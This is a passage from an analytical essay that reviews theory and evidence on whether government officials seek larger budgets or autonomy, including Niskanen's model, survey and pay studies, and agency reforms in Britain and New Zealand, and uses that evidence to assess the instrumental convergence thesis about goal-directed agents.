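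In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, the political scientists Miller and Moe (1983) rebuilt the model so that a legislative committee makes the final decision. The committee pays a flat price per unit without trying to work out the agency's costs. Congress has used such rules of thumb in practice. When it was choosing an aircraft to support ground troops, each candidate had a set price, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier, and the committee could order as many as it liked.

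The result depends on whether the committee reveals how much it values the service. If it does, officials can name the price that suits them best, and the first example gives 100 inspections again. If the committee doesn't reveal this and makes officials say first how many inspections they would do at each price, they can't do better than to answer truthfully. At any given price, promising fewer inspections would mean a smaller budget, and promising more would mean failing to deliver. The committee then picks the option it likes best from that schedule, which is 83.3 inspections for $7,986.

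That is the same number of inspections that surplus-maximizing officials chose when they held all the power, but the sponsor now keeps the $5,208. An observer therefore can't tell from the agency's output alone which side got the money.

Miller and Moe regard 83.3 inspections as the best number for society. Conybeare says they drew the competitive supply curve wrongly and that the right benchmark is 100. Which number is right depends on why inspections get more expensive. If the agency is bidding up inspectors' pay, part of the extra cost is income for inspectors, not a loss to society, which favors 100. If later inspections take more work, 83.3 is right. An agency that maximizes surplus might therefore be doing too few inspections or exactly enough.

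Miller and Moe can also reproduce Niskanen's result, but only if legislators cause it. Suppose a third of the legislature accounts for two-thirds of its demand for bridge inspections and controls the committee, while a middle third accounts for the rest of the demand and everyone pays equal taxes. The committee presents its colleagues with a single proposal, and it can raise output to 166.7 inspections, the point at which the middle group would be equally satisfied with none. If the middle group accounts for only a fifth of the demand, it will vote for no more than 60. Officials want the largest possible budget in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the legislature. Miller and Moe acknowledge that vote trading could raise the lower figure, but legislators would be responsible for that too.

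### Niskanen's revisions

Niskanen came to agree with much of this, and had begun to revise the model in *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975). His former student Weimer recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) that Niskanen was troubled that the model's most common case implied agencies with no waste. In the revised version, an official's income and perquisites depend on both the agency's output and its surplus. In a business, the surplus is profit, and a manager can usually take a share of it as pay. Civil service rules forbid this, so officials take it in other forms, such as extra staff or not having to push employees very hard. They also have reason to hide the surplus, since a sponsor that discovered the agency's true costs would offer a smaller budget the next year.

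Two decades later, in *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) wrote that the assumption of budget maximization should be dropped altogether and replaced with surplus maximization. He suspected that his years as a defense analyst had misled him. Military officers can rise only within their own service, so they have an unusually strong interest in its size, while a civilian official may be able to get promoted by moving to another agency. He also cited evidence that officials' salaries depend only weakly on their agencies' budgets. He now expected that budgets would be too large, output might be too low, and waste would be normal. The second row of the earlier table fits all three expectations when compared with the competitive industry's 100 inspections for $10,000.

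He also dropped the assumption that the sponsor is passive, having been an active budget official himself. In his later account, politicians usually threaten closer oversight to get a share of the surplus, such as jobs and contracts placed where they want them, rather than try to eliminate it. An individual legislator does the work of policing an agency but gets only a small part of the savings, so the waste can persist even when the people in charge know about it.

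Niskanen also admitted that when a legislature rejects an agency's proposal, the usual result is something like last year's budget rather than no budget. Suppose the bridge agency carried out 100 inspections for $10,000 last year, which left the sponsor $5,000 better off than with no agency at all. The sponsor will now refuse any package that leaves it with less than that gain. No package with a budget above $10,000 both meets that condition and covers the agency's costs, so officials can't use the all-or-nothing offer to get a larger budget. They regain that power when the fallback is poor for the sponsor. Niskanen notes that if a legislature fixes the fallback in dollars and prices rise, the approved budget can outgrow inflation even though nobody wants more of the service. This is one of the few mechanisms in this literature that would produce growth over time without rising demand.

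### The predictions that survive

Miller and Moe note that officials who care about surplus would act just like a profit-seeking contractor, a case they also analyze. Their formulas therefore yield six versions of the first example. Inspections have the same value to the sponsor and the same cost in every row.

| Officials maximize | Sponsor | Inspections | Budget | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
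| Budget | Takes or leaves a package | 166.7 | $19,444 | $0 |
| Budget | Pays a flat price, reveals its demand | 100 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Budget | Pays a flat price, conceals its demand | 83.3 | $7,986 | $0 |
| Surplus | Takes or leaves a package | 83.3 | $13,194 | $5,208 |
| Surplus | Pays a flat price, reveals its demand | 50 | $7,500 | $3,125 |
| Surplus | Pays a flat price, conceals its demand | 62.5 | $6,641 | $977 |

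The model is famous for predicting that agencies produce too much. In this table, that prediction holds only in the first row if the right number of inspections is 100, and only in the first two rows if the right number is 83.3. It also holds in a case outside the table, when a committee of enthusiasts controls the proposal. Budgets exceed the competitive industry's $10,000 only in the two rows where the sponsor must accept or reject a package as a whole.

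Other predictions hold up better. Officials who want surplus end up with more money than the work requires under all three kinds of sponsor, though a careful sponsor greatly reduces the excess. In every row, officials gain if the sponsor comes to value their service more, so we should expect agencies to advertise their importance whatever their officials want.

The convergence claim holds in a narrower form. Officials with quite different ends have reason to want money they can direct themselves, but not necessarily a larger agency. This narrower claim is harder to test. Anyone can look up a budget, but measuring the surplus requires knowing the lowest cost of the work, which officials have reason to conceal. Niskanen conceded that he didn't know how to frame a testable hypothesis about how much of the waste comes from officials and how much from politicians.

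In his revisions, he kept the old model only as a special case that describes "zealots", the economist Anthony Downs's term for officials devoted to what their agency produces. A zealot for bridge safety would spend the entire surplus on more inspections, and so would carry out 166.7 inspections on a budget of $19,444, the same as the budget maximizer. If *a* is 400, however, the budget maximizer stops at 400 inspections and keeps $10,000 of fat, while the zealot uses up the fat and carries out about 433 inspections on a slightly smaller budget of $79,444.

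The zealot is the only official in the model who resembles the chess robot, because the zealot wants money to pursue a single narrow goal. A zealot builds an oversized agency if the sponsor allows it. But Niskanen, who counted himself a zealot for efficiency, thought zealots usually lose, because their colleagues and the politicians above them would rather spend the surplus on something else.

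## Checking whether officials seek larger budgets

Researchers have used spending patterns, pay records, surveys and the budget requests that agencies send to their sponsors to test whether officials want larger budgets. The results conflict, partly because wanting a bigger budget, asking for one and getting one are different things.

### How budgets respond to rising costs

The most indirect approach is to work out what public spending would look like if officials behaved as Niskanen first assumed. The economist Thomas McGuire did this in 1981, using the elasticities of demand and labor that Niskanen's model implies.

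In the first example, officials get $19,444 for 166.7 inspections. If c, the base cost of each inspection, rises by 10 percent, from $75 to $82.50, the agency can afford only 156.7 inspections. The sponsor will pay less for fewer inspections, so the budget falls to $19,061. An agency with enough fat would absorb the extra cost and do the same work on the same budget. The budget doesn't rise in either case, because officials were already getting the most the sponsor would pay for the inspections. Likewise, if an agency spends its whole budget on wages and can't get a larger one, a 10 percent raise forces it to cut staff by about 9 percent.

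Actual public spending seems to behave differently. A 10 percent rise in the cost of American non-defense services raises total spending on them by about 5 percent, according to Gramlich's figures. Budget-maximizing officials with full power over their sponsors would already have obtained that extra 5 percent.

This counts against the 1968 model, but officials may still want larger budgets, as Niskanen said. If the sponsor pays a flat price and conceals its demand, the same cost increase raises the bridge agency's budget only from $7,986 to $7,997, even though its officials are still trying to maximize it. Elasticities can show that officials lack the power to set their budget, but not that they don't want a larger one. Gramlich's figures also combine many kinds of purchases, and the sponsor of a single agency might respond quite differently.

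### Whether growth pays

Niskanen's list of what officials get from a larger budget begins with salary, which is easy to check. Johnson and Libecap found no significant positive relationship between the growth of US federal agencies and the salaries of their white-collar staff in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989). As they explain in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), they estimated how earnings had changed in 45 agencies between 1980 and 1985 and compared those changes with each agency's growth in employment. Their sample was 15,000 employees on the General Schedule, the main federal white-collar pay scale.

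Only one of their many tests found a significant positive effect. By that estimate, an agency would have to double in size for its salaries to rise 4.4 percent relative to an agency that hadn't grown. This small effect was no longer significant when they left out the Defense Department.

Civil service rules explain much of the result. General Schedule employees are on a national pay plan, and Congress usually raises everyone's pay by the same percentage. Promotion depends so heavily on seniority that many qualified employees move up whether or not their agency grows. When an agency does grow, outsiders can compete for the new senior jobs as well as the junior ones.

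Growth of the whole federal workforce wasn't linked to higher pay either. Johnson and Libecap found that the pay increases Congress approved between 1949 and 1990 followed inflation but had no significant connection with growth in General Schedule employment. Over the same period, state and local employment grew by 292 percent and federal employment by only 63 percent, yet federal workers kept an average wage advantage of about 30 percent.

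Supervisors could raise pay more easily by reclassifying a job at a higher grade. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this added 3 percent to the typical General Schedule salary between 1980 and 1985, beyond what Congress had authorized. Even in the one test that linked agency growth to higher pay, an agency would have had to grow by 60 or 70 percent to raise salaries as much. Reclassification fits Niskanen's revised model better than his original one, because officials use money their agency already has to make their staff better off.

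These studies leave out the most senior career executives, who are more likely to negotiate budgets but have their own pay system outside the General Schedule. Salary is also only one item on Niskanen's list, and an official could want a larger agency for the power or reputation that comes with it.

*US Federal Budgets and Federal Employee Job Satisfaction* (Favero, Flink and Qu, 2026) combined survey and budget data from 2005 to 2020 and found some evidence that federal employees' job satisfaction rises with their agency's funding. It found little or no evidence that volatile budgets, late budgets or stopgap funding reduce satisfaction. If the first finding is right, officials have a reason besides salary to welcome larger budgets. Niskanen (1971) also suggested such a reason when he argued that growing agencies are easier to manage. But employees can like a larger budget without having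 sought it, and they may be happier because the money lets them do the agency's work properly. The second finding weakens the case that officials gather money mainly as protection against an uncertain future.

The personnel reforms that shrank the US federal workforce in 2025 don't clearly show whether officials mind their agency getting smaller. Fenizia and Makridis (2026), in *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, compared changes among federal employees with changes among other workers and found a persistent decline in engagement and job satisfaction and a temporary rise in burnout. However, Makridis and Lloyd, in *What 2025 Federal Reforms Did to Worker Engagement*, reported for the polling company Gallup that employees' experience had largely rebounded by the end of 2025, so it isn't clear how long the damage lasted. A quick recovery would suggest that employees hadn't minded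 their agency's smaller size very much, while a lasting decline would be hard to interpret because the reforms also made them fear for their own jobs.

### Asking officials directly

Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the US federal government. The executives preferred less spending than the public in most areas, including many that their own departments handled.

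Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, reported that 47 percent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of executives. The executives were more likely than the public to want more spending on only two of the survey's 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which another department handled, deserved an increase more than those programs did.

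The word "minimizing" in Dolan's title overstates this evidence. An executive who wants 3 percent more for health care wants a smaller increase than a citizen who wants 10 percent more, but still wants an increase. Dolan also acknowledges that executives know more than the public about current spending and what is politically possible. The public can ask for more of nearly everything without considering the total.

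State officials gave rather different answers. The American State Administrators Project has surveyed the heads of state agencies since 1964, with separate questions about their own agency and state government as a whole. Almost 1,400 agency heads replied to the 1978 survey, which Wright and Hebert compared with earlier rounds.

| Agency heads who wanted | 1964 | 1974 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion of state spending overall | 33% | 21% | 53% |
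| No expansion of their own agency | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| Their own agency to expand by 15% or more | 31% | nearly half | just under a third |

In 1964, another 41 percent wanted their own agency to expand by less than 15 percent. So a clear majority wanted some growth every time, but a sizeable minority wanted none. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that every official wants the largest budget available.

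The 1978 survey came a few months after California voters passed Proposition 13, which sharply limited property taxes. Opposition to overall growth had more than doubled since 1974, but opposition to growth in one's own agency had risen by only six points. Over three-quarters of agency heads still wanted their own agency to expand, so at least 28 percent must have wanted their agency to grow while opposing growth in the state as a whole. Dolan's executives did not favor their own departments in this way.

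Some of this difference may come from the questions. Dolan asked about broad areas of national policy, whereas the state survey asked agency heads about their own agencies' budgets. Inflation is another complication. Consumer prices rose by about 1 percent in 1964 and 11 percent in 1974, so an agency head thinking in dollars could have asked for a 10 percent increase in 1974 and still expected to do less. Only 42 percent of the agency heads who received the 1978 questionnaire returned it, and those who didn't may have had different views.

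Later studies of the same surveys confirm that officials vary a great deal in how much expansion they want. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight rounds from 1964 to 1998 and found that a substantial share of agency heads wanted no expansion of their own agency or of the state budget. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, call such officials "budget minimizers", although wanting no expansion isn't the same as wanting a cut. They examined about 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008 and found that governors, client groups, state budget rules and the condition of the state's finances all affected whether officials held this view, as did the administrators' own characteristics and attitudes. This suggests that officials' desire for larger budgets depends partly on their circumstances.

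Officials' views on spending also varied with the kind of agency they ran. In 1978, Wright and Hebert found that the heads of criminal justice and human services agencies were especially likely to favor expanding state spending, while nearly 80 percent of those running staff agencies, which provide services such as personnel management to the rest of the government, thought it should be restrained. Someone who runs a prison system may want money to serve its mission, for example by relieving overcrowding, but may also hear demands for more posts from guards and their union. Researchers can't separate these reasons if they ask officials only how much they want and not why. The comparison with AI agents depends on officials wanting money for the mission.

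### What agencies request

Budget requests look like better evidence than surveys because officials have something to gain or lose by them. For a dissertation on budgeting, Lewis Friedman interviewed department heads, executives and legislators in fourteen middle-sized Michigan cities. Department heads asked for more than they had received the year before. The executive cut their requests but still recommended an increase, and the legislature then cut the budget further.

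This pattern fits budget maximization, but it could also arise among officials who only want to keep their current budgets. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote a classic account of federal budgeting in 1964, pointed out that agencies pad their requests because they expect cuts. Reviewers make cuts partly because they expect padding, so an official who submits an honest figure will probably end up with too little. If an official wants exactly last year's $100 million and expects the executive and then the legislature to cut 10 percent each, the right request is about $123 million, since 123 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 100. That request is 23 percent above last year's budget, even though the official wants no increase.

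Padding also doesn't show how much an official wants money. Gill's *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* describes a model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen in which an agency reports its costs to a legislature that sometimes checks them. The agency gets a larger budget by overstating its costs if the legislature would buy nearly the same amount at any price, and by understating them if a low price would persuade the legislature to buy much more. Officials who are afraid of getting caught generally distort the figures less. Officials who want money equally badly could therefore overstate their costs, understate them or report them truthfully.

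Another problem with federal requests is that agencies don't write them freely. *Budget Development in OMB* (Bromiley and Crecine, 1980) describes the process at the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. The office first settled on a total that suited the president's economic policy. In August or September it sent each major agency a "ceiling letter" with a target for its request, and the agencies submitted their formal requests in October. Hearings followed, and an agency that disliked the result could appeal to the office's director and occasionally to the president. An agency's request may therefore reflect its ceiling more than the budget its officials would like.

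Three imaginary officials show how much the measures can differ. Each had a budget of 100 last year. Ana wants 100 again but asks for more because she expects two cuts. Ben would like 130, but a ceiling letter limits his request to 105. Carla thinks her agency could manage with a little less and asks for no increase, but the legislature gives her a new program to run.

| Official | Wants | Requests | Receives |
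|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 123 | 100 |
| Ben | 130 | 105 | 102 |
| Carla | 95 | 100 | 120 |

If all three answered honestly, a survey would identify Ben as the budget maximizer. A study of requests would identify Ana, and a study of budgets would identify Carla, who wanted the least. Arapis and Bowling also distinguish preferences from requests, treating preferences as the starting point for requests that officials then adjust for strategic reasons.

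### Pournelle's iron law

The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle expressed a popular suspicion about officials in his "iron law of bureaucracy". He claimed that every bureaucracy contains some people devoted to its goals and others devoted to the organization itself, and that the second group always ends up in control. He put dedicated teachers and many NASA engineers in the first group, and many school administrators and much of NASA's headquarters staff in the second.

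Dolan's survey is a useful check on Pournelle's law because it covered the kind of people who, according to Pournelle, end up in control of bureaucracies. If devotion to the organization means wanting more money for it, executives at Health and Human Services should have been unusually eager to spend on health. They wanted less health spending than the public did and thought schools had a better claim to an increase. This is strong evidence against the version of the law that applies to every bureaucracy.

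Devotion to an organization could also mean protecting its jobs, procedures and promotions, and Pournelle did say that the second group writes the rules and controls promotions. Dolan didn't ask about any of this. The seniority rules and regraded jobs that Johnson and Libecap describe fit this version of Pournelle's claim better. But they credit federal employees' favorable rules mainly to unions that lobbied Congress, which is a different explanation from one type of person taking over each agency. A proper test would have to identify the two groups before anyone knew who would be in charge. Otherwise researchers could too easily assume that whoever runs an agency cared more about the organization than about its goals.

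### A defense of Niskanen

A defender of Niskanen could reply that Dolan should have asked about the money agencies spend on running themselves. Nearly all Social Security spending goes to retired and disabled people and their families, so an executive could oppose larger pensions and still want the largest possible budget for running the agency. Spending on health care and AIDS research also includes large sums that the department passes on to hospitals, states and universities. This is Friedman's point about Abe and his tax-form paper, and it makes the gap between 47 percent and under 10 percent very weak evidence of what officials want for themselves.

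The defender could add that questionnaire answers have no consequences for the officials who give them. An executive may sincerely believe that the government spends too much, then go to a budget hearing and argue for as much money as possible, because the agency's staff expect it and any money it gives up will probably go to another agency instead of back to taxpayers. This is consistent with the state agency heads who wanted growth for their own agencies but not for the state as a whole. Their answers also changed considerably after a tax revolt, which suggests that some of them were reporting how much growth they thought they could get rather than how much they wanted.

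This is a good defense of the idea that officials pursue money, but it doesn't overcome the evidence against the original model. Pay records still show little reward for making an agency bigger. In 1964, when state spending was growing quickly and well before Proposition 13, a quarter of state agency heads said they wanted no expansion of their own agency. The defense works better for Niskanen's revised theory, in which officials want money they can use freely, but none of these surveys measured the desire for that kind of money separately.

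The defense also makes the theory hard to refute. If survey answers commit officials to nothing, requests are bargaining moves and budgets depend on the sponsor, almost any result is compatible with officials secretly wanting more. An official who turned down money that was really on offer would be harder to explain away, because refusing would mean losing the money.

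## Looking at agencies that refuse money or tasks

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson described several agencies that turned down money or tried to avoid new work. Growing agencies are easy to find, so refusals are a better test of the claim that organizations seek resources.

### Wilson's reluctant agencies

Under J. Edgar Hoover, its director from 1924 to 1972, the FBI stayed out of drug enforcement, although the work would have brought it money and agents. According to the policy consultant davekasten's review of the book, Wilson's explanation is that drug trafficking, unlike a kidnapping, could not be solved, so any agency that took it on would be failing in public for years. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Investigators*, an earlier book by Wilson on the FBI, mentions that Hoover also wanted to keep his agents away from temptation. Drug investigators handle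 a lot of cash, and a few bribed agents could have ruined the FBI's name. The FBI took on drug cases only in 1982, ten years after Hoover died.

Wilson also described how the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which was about two-thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less Pentagon oversight. Social Security Administration staff had cheered when their offices opened on evenings and weekends to help retired people get their checks, but when Congress gave them disability benefits to run, they hated having to decide who was really disabled. They missed deadlines, morale collapsed, and the agency was in constant conflict with Congress. This last case is weaker than the others because the agency did take the work.

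Wilson chose these examples to illustrate a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often agencies refuse money or tasks. They do show that officials don't always want a larger budget, which fits the surveys in which many agency heads wanted no expansion.

He gave two explanations, culture and autonomy. People who have done a job for years have a settled idea of what their agency is for, and they resist tasks that conflict with it. His earlier book, quoted in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*, called the desire for autonomy "the dominant motive of public executives", ahead of large budgets, new powers or more employees. He defined an agency as autonomous to the degree that it can act independently of the groups with authority to constrain it. Executives gain autonomy by building up so much good will and prestige that attacking them becomes risky.

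The two explanations apply to different people. The Regulatory Review describes how Wilson divides an agency into operators, who do the basic work and create its culture; managers; and executives, who guard its turf and autonomy. A clerk who dislikes questioning disabled people and a director who fears a corruption scandal may both oppose a new task, and an outsider would see only that the agency opposed it.

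Hoover's first years as director show the risk of reading too much into one refusal. He cut the number of agents from 441 in 1924 to 339 in 1929 and gave back $300,000 of a $2.4 million budget, or an eighth, according to Crime Library's *The Life and Career of J. Edgar Hoover*, a popular biography. He had taken over a bureau with a bad reputation, and he was firing people he thought unfit and raising standards for new recruits. By the time he died, the FBI had thousands of agents. Someone who studied only the 1920s would have thought he didn't want money. He may not have wanted it then, or he may have expected thrift to benefit him later. The figures fit both explanations.

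### Dunleavy's division of the budget

Patrick Dunleavy offered a more general theory of why senior officials might give money up. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, complained that economists had been vague about what officials want and had assumed that every agency is a "line" agency, a hierarchy that delivers a service with its own staff. He set out his alternative, the bureau-shaping model, in a book in 1991. It divides an agency's money by who ends up spending it, and Shaw, in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, gives these definitions:

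- The **core budget** covers the agency's own running costs, such as wages and rent.
- The **bureau budget** is the core budget plus what the agency pays to the private sector, including contracts and welfare benefits.
- The **program budget** is the bureau budget plus money for which the agency is responsible but which other public bodies administer.

A fourth category adds what other public bodies spend from their own resources under the agency's control.

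The core budget pays for wages and new posts. Dunleavy argues that its growth mostly helps the lower and middle ranks, who get safer jobs and more chances of promotion. Senior officials, whose jobs are already safe, gain more from the rest of the bureau budget, because contracts and benefits bring them prestige and grateful clients. Money passed on to other public bodies does very little for anyone in the agency.

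Senior officials also have to do most of the work of winning a larger budget, while everyone below them shares the benefit. Each of them would often gain more by putting the same effort into getting a more attractive job. According to Dunleavy, they want to advise ministers on policy in a small unit close to the center of government. Officials who want such a job might welcome a budget cut. They can move to a unit of this kind, or turn their own agency into one by reorganizing it and handing routine or troublesome work to someone else.

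A hypothetical housing department has a program budget of $400 million. Its core budget is $20 million, of which $14 million pays for offices that process rent subsidies and $6 million for a headquarters that advises the minister. The subsidies themselves cost $80 million, and the other $300 million goes to local councils as grants.

| Housing department ($ million) | Core | Bureau | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
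| At the start | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| The legislature adds 400 in grants to councils | 20 | 100 | 800 |
| Another agency takes over all subsidies and grants | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the legislature adds the grants, the program budget doubles. The senior official who runs the department gets no raise, no new staff and no extra money to direct, but has twice as much to answer for if a council wastes its share. When another agency takes over everything except the headquarters, the department loses more than 98 percent of its original budget, but the official has more time for the minister. A study of total budgets would wrongly count the first change as a large gain for the official and the second as a large loss.

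This also makes the Agriculture Department's behavior less strange. Nearly all the food stamp money went to recipients, so if the department had given up two-thirds of its budget, its officials would have lost far less than two-thirds of the money they could use themselves.

### Two reforms that tested the model

In 1988 the British government began the Next Steps program, which moved work such as paying benefits out of the main departments and into separate executive agencies, each with its own chief executive. If Dunleavy was right, senior officials should have preferred policy work to management, encouraged the change, and ended up with less to manage.

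In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) checked this using interviews with 77 senior civil servants from four departments, 51 of them retired. Some preferred policy work, but others liked management or wanted a mixture. Many didn't accept that policy and management were separate, and one said the hardest management task was managing how policy gets made. None thought the civil service had started the reform, and Peter Kemp, the official in charge of it, recalled that Whitehall had received the original report with "a dull thud". The interviewees traced the reform to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, who backed Kemp.

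The results were the opposite of what the model predicts. Over 80 percent said the management role of permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in each department, had grown, and nobody said their policy role had. One permanent secretary had spent about half his time on policy before the reform and less than 30 percent afterwards, a change he said he welcomed.

Interviews with officials aren't decisive, because officials might misremember their motives or prefer to look obedient, and Dunleavy himself relied on budget figures instead. The outcome isn't decisive either, since officials could have supported the change because they wrongly expected it to leave them with less to manage. But some Home Office officials openly disliked losing control of the prisons, partly because they would no longer be able to take jobs there. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials are eager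 to give up operational work.

New Zealand provides a cleaner comparison because one reform affected two departments at once. In 1998 the government merged the Department of Social Welfare's benefit-payment service with the Department of Labour's employment service. Shaw found that Social Welfare's senior managers had wanted to shed their delivery work for years and argued hard for the merger. They also persuaded ministers to apply a new work requirement to all working-age beneficiaries, which raised the number of people it covered from 82,672 to 354,234 and strengthened the case for a merged service. So they argued for expanding the program while also arguing to shrink their own department. Social Welfare had 5,980 staff in June 1997, and by late 1999 it had become a policy ministry with fewer than 200.

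Labour's officials fought the same merger, and their department lost 1,294 of its 2,196 staff. They objected that their policy advisers would get worse information without the employment service. If that was their real reason, they wanted to keep a resource because it served the department's work, as step 3 of the argument about organizations requires. Social Welfare's officials, by contrast, seem to have wanted a different kind of job.

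The main criticism of Dunleavy's model is that it assumes what officials value instead of investigating it. The model also depends on nearly all senior officials sharing a taste for policy work. Marsh and colleagues add that he left out a public service ethos, under which officials who disliked Next Steps still thought they should carry out an elected government's wishes. The model also understates the role of politicians. Marsh and colleagues quote a review in which Tullock observed that the outside world can stop bureau-shaping as easily as it can stop the expansion Niskanen described. Shaw's evidence supports a modest version of the theory, in which some senior officials will accept a smaller agency in exchange for better work when ministers give them the chance.

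### How some American agencies won autonomy

Neither Wilson's account nor Dunleavy's explains why some agencies get their way much more often than others. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, compared three American departments from the Civil War to the 1920s. He defines autonomy more strictly than Wilson does. Officials have it when they act as they wish and politicians let them, even though the politicians would have preferred a different action or none.

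In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Agriculture Department, got Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own. Two years earlier, the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, had denounced the plan and called Pinchot's bureau a fraud. Pinchot publicized the bureau's work until much of the press believed nobody else knew as much about forests, and he built a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers. Once he had the reserves, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law had never mentioned. A colleague, Harvey Wiley, won the food and drug law of 1906 in much the same way, with the support of more than a hundred organizations. The Post Office first reduced its deficit and then got savings banks and a parcel service, ideas that had met resistance in Congress in the 1890s. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic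 Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), which summarizes the book, points out that the people behind such changes were mostly bureau chiefs in the middle of the hierarchy.

The Interior Department started with more resources than Agriculture, which was one of the smallest departments. Interior managed vast public lands, paid out billions of dollars in veterans' pensions, and from 1902 had over $100 million to spend at its own discretion on irrigating the West. Carpenter nevertheless calls it perhaps the most politically feeble agency of its time. Its Reclamation Service squandered the irrigation money, and Congress responded with outside reviews and tight control of its funds. In these cases, money didn't produce autonomy. Carpenter attributes autonomy to a reputation, backed by real ability, for doing something useful that nobody else could do, together with supporters from so many different groups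 that no single party or interest controlled them.

Carpenter also reports that a weak agency tried to give up a task. In 1920, Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to draw up a national plan for merging railroads. The Commission was so badly organized for planning that in 1926, 1927 and 1928 it asked Congress to take the job away.

Some of Carpenter's cases can be read another way. The political scientist Samuel Kernell argues that Congress wanted the Post Office to close small local post offices and let the agency take the blame, according to notes on adambrown.info. If so, postal officials were doing what Congress privately wanted. Caughey et al. (2019) argue that autonomy requires independence of will as well as of action. To establish autonomy, a historian needs evidence of what officials and politicians each wanted before the decision, not just a record of officials getting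 their way.

Reputation can explain why Pinchot fought for more work and the FBI avoided it. An agency gains prestige and allies from tasks it does well and loses them on tasks it does badly. Pinchot is also the strongest example so far in favor of the argument about organizations. He wanted the forests so that he could put them under tighter rules, and he sought jurisdiction, publicity and allies to do so. He resembles the officials whom Downs called zealots. But he sought the particular powers his plan needed rather than whatever was available.

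### The reply that autonomy is a means too

Defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis can answer Wilson that they expect agents to seek freedom from interference as well as resources. An agency that turns down money to stay independent has exchanged one useful means for another, so its refusal fits the thesis.

The answer is correct but incomplete. Suppose an agency has $100 million to spend as it likes, and the legislature offers $20 million more on condition that an outside board approves every project. If the board would block a quarter of the agency's useful work, the agency would get only $90 million worth of work done with its $120 million. An agency that cared only about its mission would refuse the offer. The armed services that accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less oversight may have reasoned this way, and so may Hoover when he kept his agents out of drug work.

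The same reasoning can explain any decision, however. We say that the agency refused the $20 million because it valued autonomy, but if it had accepted, we could have said that it valued resources. Nobody has measured how much autonomy is worth how much money, so we can always choose an exchange rate afterwards that fits the decision. Marsh and colleagues raise this problem for theories of self-interested officials in general, quoting the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that egotists and altruists alike appear to maximize their own utility "in the enchanted world of definitions".

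If refusing money is compatible with the thesis, as the reply holds, then a rising budget can't by itself be evidence for it. Tarsney's proof about the limits of ranking options by power leads to the same conclusion. Anyone who accepts the reply can no longer cite the Secret Service's $3 billion as evidence.

The thesis becomes testable again if we specify in advance the officials' goal and how each option would affect it. The best evidence would come from offering the same agency money with outside control and, separately, the same amount with no conditions. Officials who want autonomy as a means should refuse the first offer if the control would do enough damage, and accept the second. Refusing the second as well would count against the thesis if their mission could use the money and accepting it would harm neither their reputation nor their later budgets. Hoover's $300,000 is the closest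 of these cases to such a refusal, but it is weak evidence because he had a reputation to rebuild.

If officials protected their autonomy even when this made their agency worse at its job, that would also count against the thesis as applied to missions, because they would want autonomy for its own sake. Wilson wrote that a detective wants above all "to be left alone and to be backed up", which sounds more like a wish for a quiet life than a plan for solving crimes. We could test this by offering detectives closer supervision that clearly helped them solve more cases, since those who wanted autonomy as a means of solving cases would accept it.

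The reply works least well for New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare. Its officials gave up nearly all their staff and budget for work they preferred, and nothing in Shaw's account suggests that they also gained more freedom from ministers. Calling interesting work a resource would stretch the word to cover everything that anyone wants. A more natural reading is that these officials had final goals of their own, which a smaller department served better. Since the department's mission didn't determine their choice, the case leaves open what an agent with no other goal would have done.

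## Telling growth that serves a mission from a change of mission

New Zealand's welfare officials gave up most of their department so that they could do work they preferred. Other organizations have kept their staff, offices and supporters but changed their mission. A large budget may then have little to do with the original mission. Sociologists call it goal displacement when another goal, often maintaining the organization or following its procedures, replaces the stated one.

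### How another goal takes over

The German sociologist Robert Michels thought he had seen this in the Social Democratic Party, which had over a million members at its height before the First World War. He had belonged to it from 1902 to 1907. Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, describes how the leaders of such a party slip out of its members' control:

1. A mass party can't settle everything in a meeting, so its members choose delegates. They watch them closely at first. In the early days of an Italian farmworkers' league, a representative needed a paper signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages.
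2. The work becomes more complicated, and salaried experts take it over.
3. The members can't easily replace these experts, who stay for years and come to regard their posts as their own property.

The leaders then put the party ahead of its purpose. Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy* that party officials lived differently from the workers they represented and depended on the party for their income. Michels illustrates the appeal of these jobs with the party's training school, where 52 of 141 students already worked for the labor movement, 49 found work in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to return to manual labor. Those who went back were apt to resent the party for it. Michels concluded that a party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself", and used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties didn't oppose the First World War as their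 principles required.

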